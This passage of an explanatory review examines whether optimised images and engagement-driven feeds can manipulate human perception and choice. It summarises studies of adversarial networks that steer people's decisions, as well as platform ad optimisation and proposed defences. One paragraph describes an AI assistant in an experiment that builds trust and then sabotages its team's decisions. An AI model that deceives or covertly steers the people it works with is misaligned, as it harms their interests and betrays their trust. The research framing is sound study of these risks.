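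Even if a perturbation worked, ordinary methods might change an impression far more. A picture editor can choose an unflattering frame from hundreds taken at the same event, then crop or darken it. Choosing and cropping also leave no altered pixels for anyone to discover. A hidden perturbation would be more useful to someone who had to publish a particular photograph and couldn't be seen to edit it, which is a narrower danger than the original suggestion implies.

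### Whether a feeling is an easier target than a category

Feelings and impressions should be easier to influence than object recognition in one respect, because a second look does less to correct them. Someone who looks again at an altered photograph of a dog finds more evidence that it shows a dog, and this can outweigh a perturbation that suggests a cat. A second look at a stranger's portrait provides hardly any evidence about whether the stranger is honest. And if a photograph of a beach leaves someone slightly uneasy, there is no correct feeling that looking again could restore.

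Feelings also vary by degree, so a small perturbation designed to cause unease could in principle make every viewer slightly more uneasy. A small perturbation towards "cat", by contrast, would not change the answer of a viewer who is sure that the animal is a dog. An attacker might find the effect on feelings useful if it could be repeated across thousands of pictures. But this assumes that faint perturbations affect people's feelings at all, which nobody seems to have tested.

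The main reason to doubt that optimised images can control feelings is that feelings depend heavily on meaning. Graham and colleagues found that the deep layers of networks, which represent content, predict ratings best. Marczak-Czajka and colleagues found that simple properties of images without content hardly predicted whether people liked them. If a photograph of a funeral is sad because it shows a funeral, a perturbation that leaves the funeral in place can do little to change that feeling. Turning the funeral into a wedding would change it, but an attacker free to alter the image that much could use an ordinary picture of a wedding instead of an optimised image.

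Meaning also varies with personal history more than categories do. Nearly everyone agrees that a picture shows a dog, but a person who was once badly bitten may not enjoy it. Models of average ratings miss this. If a person's departures from the average are unrelated to the model's predictions, then

$$r_{\text{model, person}} \approx r_{\text{model, average}} \times r_{\text{average, person}}$$

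If a network's predictions correlate with the group average at 0.73, and one viewer's ratings correlate with that average at 0.5, the predictions would correlate with that viewer's ratings at only about 0.37, and so explain roughly 13% of the variation in them. The viewers who split into two camps over the same deep-dreamed images are a more extreme case, because a change that pleased one camp might well annoy the other. Age matters too. Gilbert and colleagues, whose participants were mostly undergraduates, note that responses to pleasant pictures tend to weaken with age, while responses to unpleasant ones grow stronger.

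Reactions to a picture can also change as people get used to it. Jang and Kragel note that their models could not capture amygdala responses that faded during the film or depended on what viewers had learned from earlier scenes. Most of the other experiments measured a reaction within seconds of a picture appearing, and none tested whether a feeling lasted into the next day. An alarming image may lose its force by the tenth viewing, which limits how useful a single optimised picture could be. A video feed can keep showing new pictures, so getting used to any one of them would matter less, though viewers may also tire of all pictures of that kind.

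## Searching on people's own responses, and what a reliable exploit would need

An attacker doesn't need a model of the brain. They can show people variants of an image, keep those that get the desired response and make new variants from them. Ponce and colleagues evolved images in much the same way, using a monkey neuron's firing rate to guide the search. With human viewers, an attacker would use clicks, ratings or choices instead.

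### What each answer costs

This kind of search is much harder to run on people than on a classifier, which gives the same scores for the same picture every time. People's answers vary, and an image that strongly affects one person may do nothing to another. Some people also hardly look at the images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, collected judgements of handwritten digits from 400 people online and excluded 154 of the participants because of their answers on check trials.

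A search can succeed even when people's answers are noisy. *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants* (2025) tested a system that tunes a simulated retinal implant (a device that restores crude vision by stimulating the retina) from the user's own choices. In earlier tests with simulated users, the search worked even when those users chose at random two times out of three. Real participants made the same choice as the simulated user in only about half of the trials, and the final images were less accurate than in simulation, but participants still overwhelmingly preferred the optimised result. Unlike the targets of an attack, these participants wanted the search to succeed.

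### An adversary trained against a model of human choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, considered training an attacking program directly on people and judged it unfeasible, because people respond slowly and the program would need too many responses. They used a fitted model of people instead:

1. Record people's choices in an ordinary version of a task.
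2. Fit a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict each person's next choice.
3. Train a second network, the adversary, by trial and error against the first one, which can play as many rounds as necessary.
4. Let the adversary run the task with new people.

In the first task, people chose 100 times between a square on the left and a square on the right. A smiling or sad face told them whether they had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each:

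$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}\{a_t = \text{target}\}\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t} r_t(\text{target}) = \sum_{t} r_t(\text{other}) = 25$$

Here $a_t$ is the person's choice on trial $t$, and $r_t$ is 1 for a square that would give a reward on that trial and 0 otherwise. The adversary learned to place rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went undiscovered. For example, people who had just tried the other square without getting a reward tended to go back to the target, and the adversary then put a reward on the square they had left.

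The second task tested self-control. People pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one, which made up 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and had no information about how each person was responding. It moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes.

The third was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the partner could return any amount. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to maximise its own earnings as the partner and another to make the two players' earnings equal. The first adversary repaid generously early on, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

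| Task | People behind the model | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
| Holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random |
| Trust game, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | Significantly smaller gap in earnings than with random repayments |

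The adversary exploited how people learn from rewards, lose concentration and trust others, not how they see. The participants saw plain squares and shapes, presumably correctly. The experiment therefore shows that an optimiser can steer people by using a model fitted to other people, but it provides no evidence that an image can steer them.

The model also has to match the chooser being targeted. The adversary trained against the fitted model of human choice got that model to pick the target option 76.4% of the time. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, managed only 58.1% on the same human model. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* reports a similar drop in simulation. Rewards scheduled using the correct model of a simulated chooser produced the desired choice 64% of the time, compared with 53% for a schedule based on the wrong model. A simple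 schedule designed by intuition did slightly better than the wrong model, at 55%.

A rule based on intuition about people can match a trained network. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, wrote one by hand for a competition with the same limit of 25 rewards per option. The rule made the target pay in a regular pattern with slowly lengthening gaps, and broke the pattern whenever the person tried the alternative. The 262 participants chose the target 69.8% of the time. Favouring the target cost them money, since those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average and the rest found 24.6.

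Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that the handwritten rule beat every other entry. But the organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that quantitative models shaped behaviour better than qualitative principles did. The two papers may be comparing different sets of entries, because the handwritten rule reacted to each choice while many other entries fixed their rewards in advance.

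People also differed greatly in how far they could be steered. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed adversarial rewards in the two-square and holding-back tasks and classed 36% of people as resistant. A person's pattern of choices before the manipulation predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. An attacker could use such a prediction to pick the easiest targets.

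*Learning to Lie* (2025) applied a similar method to 25 human teams working with an AI assistant, again exploiting trust rather than visual perception. The assistant did not attack during the first ten rounds, then tried to damage the team's decisions for the next 15. When it used a model learned from data, the teams scored significantly worse than expected from their early rounds. An attack based on a simpler psychological model had no significant effect.

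### What platforms learn from clicks

Companies with huge audiences can afford to search on people directly. *Dynamic Click Destinations* (2026) describes three-week tests on an advertising platform in which each group of users saw more than 100 billion eligible adverts. With that much data, the company could measure a gain of 0.06% in value to advertisers. (The test changed whether a click opened a website or an app, so it involved no change to the pictures.)

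*AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of optimising video on viewers' responses. The system, built at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, produced video adverts in groups of 12, each group for one product, and showed them to users at random. Once a video had at least 1,000 views, the team could use its click rate for training. In a month they collected a million pairs, each containing the best and worst performers from one group. If no video appeared in two pairs, that took at least 2 billion views.

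Even so, each comparison was very noisy. Suppose that 12 videos are equally good, that 1 viewer in 100 clicks, and that each video gets 1,000 views. The average is 10 clicks, but luck alone will typically give the best video about 15 and the worst about 5. Detecting a real improvement of 2.7% in a 1% click rate, at two standard errors, takes about

$$n \approx \frac{8\,p(1-p)}{\Delta^2} = \frac{8 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{0.00027^2} \approx 1.1 \text{ million}$$

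views of each version. Bu and colleagues dealt with the noise by training a model on all the pairs at once to predict which video would do better. It was right 60.85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then used it to improve the system that designs the adverts, and the click rate rose by 2.72%.

Personalised video has produced gains of similar size. The Chinese platform Kuaishou, which has over 400 million daily users, generates adverts to match the interests it infers for each user. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, report that this raised advertising revenue by 1.87% over a strong recommendation system. About half of that gain, 0.9%, came from choosing existing videos better, without generating any. The system makes its videos in advance because generation is too slow to do while someone scrolls. It is a step towards the live, personal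 feed that worries Sohl-Dickstein, but its measured effect so far is on advertising revenue.

Still pictures can have larger effects when the original is dull. *Pinterest Canvas* (2026) reports that replacing the plain white background of product photographs with a generated one raised the click rate on Pinterest by 18%. Clicks that lasted at least 30 seconds rose by only 7.6%, so much of the extra interest was brief. The gains were smaller in *Creative4U* (2025), which made its comparison with a stronger alternative. It used an AI model to choose between advertising pictures on the shopping site Taobao, and got 1.3% to 2.4% more clicks than an automated method that learns from trial and error.

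Other systems optimise for the time people spend on them. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a short-video recommender that learns from how long people watch each video compared with others of similar length. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit* that, according to Meta, better AI recommendations have increased the time people spend on Instagram.

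All these results concern attention, buying or time spent. Someone can click on a sofa because it looks better in a furnished room, or watch longer because the next video suits them, while seeing everything correctly. Regret would be a better sign of exploitation, since it suggests that people reject their own response. Lex (2026) surveyed 302 people for *Quantifying the Engagement Trap* and found that short-video users with ADHD reported more regret and distress, and lost track of time more, than other users did. The survey compared groups of people rather than different feeds, so it can't show how much of this the recommendations caused.

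### Images tuned to what one person sees

Wei and colleagues come closest to using people's responses to control perception. They generated ambiguous handwritten digits, recorded how 246 people read them, and fitted a model to each person. These models predicted people's answers to the digits about 5% more accurately than a model of the whole group did.

In a second experiment, 18 people each judged about 500 digits. The team updated each person's model and used pairs of models to generate new digits that one person should read as, for example, a 3 and the other as a 7. The two people gave the two intended answers, one each in either order, about 3% more often than with the digits from the first round. When they did, each person gave the answer intended for them about 12% more often.

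A few hundred answers were therefore enough to tailor images slightly to one person's perception. But the digits were ambiguous from the start, and participants had to choose a digit from 0 to 9, so neither answer was a clear mistake like calling an obvious photograph of a dog a cat. The result gives some support to the worry about personalised images, because it shows that personal differences in perception are predictable enough for an optimiser to use.

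### What a reliable exploit needs

An image that reliably exploited perception would need to meet five requirements, and no experiment has met them all at once:

| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable target response | Shown | Experimenters record what people report seeing, and platforms record clicks and viewing time. Feelings are harder to measure. |
| Enough feedback | Partly shown | Platforms collect billions of responses, but these are clicks. Experiments on perception have far fewer answers. |
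| An effect across people | Partly shown | Images from robust classifiers steered people's answers 60% of the time on average, in a nine-way forced choice. |
| Survival under free viewing and repetition | Partly shown for free viewing, not shown for repetition | A small bias remains when people can look for as long as they like. No experiment described here tested whether it lasts through repeated exposure. |
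| A way to deliver it | Shown for ordinary generated images and video | Advertising systems already deliver them. Nobody has shown that a faint perturbation keeps its effect on people in a real feed. |

Getting an exploit in front of people may be the easiest part of an attack, because viewers would have little reason to find one more AI-generated video suspicious. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, describes a study in which the video-software company Kapwing classed 59% of the content TikTok showed to new accounts as AI-generated junk.

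### One viewer and a million

A small effect on people's choices could be almost useless against a particular person but still decide a close vote. Suppose an altered picture raises the chance that a viewer picks one of two options from 50% to 55%. It would change that viewer's choice only about 5 times in 100, and an observer would need about 400 choices from the viewer to distinguish the bias from chance. But if a million people each chose once, about 550,000 would pick the favoured option instead of 500,000, while chance alone would typically move the total by about 500.

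Veerabadran and colleagues measured biases of about this size, averaged over their four perturbation budgets, when people compared two altered copies of a photograph. Multiplying those biases by the size of an electorate would be a mistake, because the experimenters had removed nearly every other reason to prefer one copy, and people have strong reasons for most real choices.

In the simple model of evidence and noise used earlier for these paired choices, moving a choice from 50% to 55% takes a push of 0.126 standard deviations. Suppose that only 100,000 of the million people are undecided, and that half of the other 900,000 have a 99% chance of choosing one option and half have a 99% chance of choosing the other. The push then gains 5,000 choices among the undecided and about 3,000 among everyone else. That is roughly 8,000 in total, compared with 50,000 if all million were undecided.

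Even that is generous, because the experimenters asked people about the quality that the perturbation was meant to change, whereas a voter sees a photograph among hundreds of other things, perhaps days before voting. An experiment would also have to show that a slight difference in how a face looks changes how people vote.

### The case for worry and the case for doubt

Veerabadran and colleagues call it concerning that perturbations computed on artificial networks can alter human perception, though they say they did not directly test the practical implications. George and colleagues worry about a different route, because billions of people use systems that control when rewards arrive. Together with Sohl-Dickstein's fear of a personalised feed, these concerns make a serious case. Platforms already have the audience, the generators and the feedback. A search keeps whatever works, so it can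 exploit a weakness that nobody understands or intends to exploit.

The goal given to the search may also have little to do with what is good for viewers. Bu and colleagues trained a second model to judge adverts by human standards of quality. It picked the advert with more clicks only 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance.

The best-documented reason for doubt about perception comes from Dujmović and colleagues, who found that people's agreement with a machine depended heavily on which answers the experimenters offered. Effects on behaviour can also shrink after correction for the tendency to publish only successes. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a review of "nudges", small changes in how people encounter a choice, such as a different default option. After this correction, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations. In the simple model above, that would raise the probability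 of choosing an option from 50% to about 51.6%.

The platform results support both sides. Billions of views produced improvements of only a few percent, which doesn't look like the discovery of an irresistible stimulus. But the companies compared new systems with ones they had already optimised, so these figures don't show how strongly the whole feed affects people. The doubts about a reliable exploit apply most to faint perturbations, and less to a feed that can change everything on the screen and keep adjusting to the viewer.

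### Defences for people and platforms

A viewer's simplest defence is to look at an image for longer and check it against another source. This works better for verifying what a photograph shows than for countering the impression it makes, and it is impractical for someone watching hundreds of short videos.

Limits on flashing images are the best-supported defence, but they rely on a short list of dangerous properties, and nobody has such a list for images optimised to change a viewer's judgement.

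Platforms can change what their systems optimise. Bu and colleagues were concerned that clicks might reward clickbait and visual glitches, so they also had their system optimise for the quality model's score. With clicks as the only goal, the quality model scored the new videos above the old ones 51.7% of the time. With both goals, this rose to 55.9%, while the click model's figure fell only from 61.0% to 60.5%. These figures are based on the models' scores, so they don't prove that viewers were better off, but they suggest that a platform can add the quality goal with little loss of clicks.

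Another option is to undo the optimisation. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) describes a procedure that makes the pictures in a choice look more alike and moves optimised versions back towards their originals. This could help an online shop present competing products fairly, but the procedure requires access to the originals and alters them too.

George and colleagues propose auditing platforms for hidden steering. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's record of choices and rewards, then raise an alarm if the user's behaviour moved outside its normal range. The method distinguished manipulated from ordinary behaviour in two laboratory tasks. On a real platform, people's habits also change because of a new job or hobby, which could cause false alarms. The method is also designed to detect steering through rewards, and would need changes to detect steering through images.

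Users could also refuse personalisation. Australia may soon let people opt out of social media algorithms, according to eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026). A personalised search would then lack the responses it needs from anyone who opted out, but a company could still show them an advert already optimised on other people. Lex also asked users about several possible design changes for people with ADHD. Their opinions can help designers decide what to build, but only a trial could show whether the changes reduce regret or lost time.
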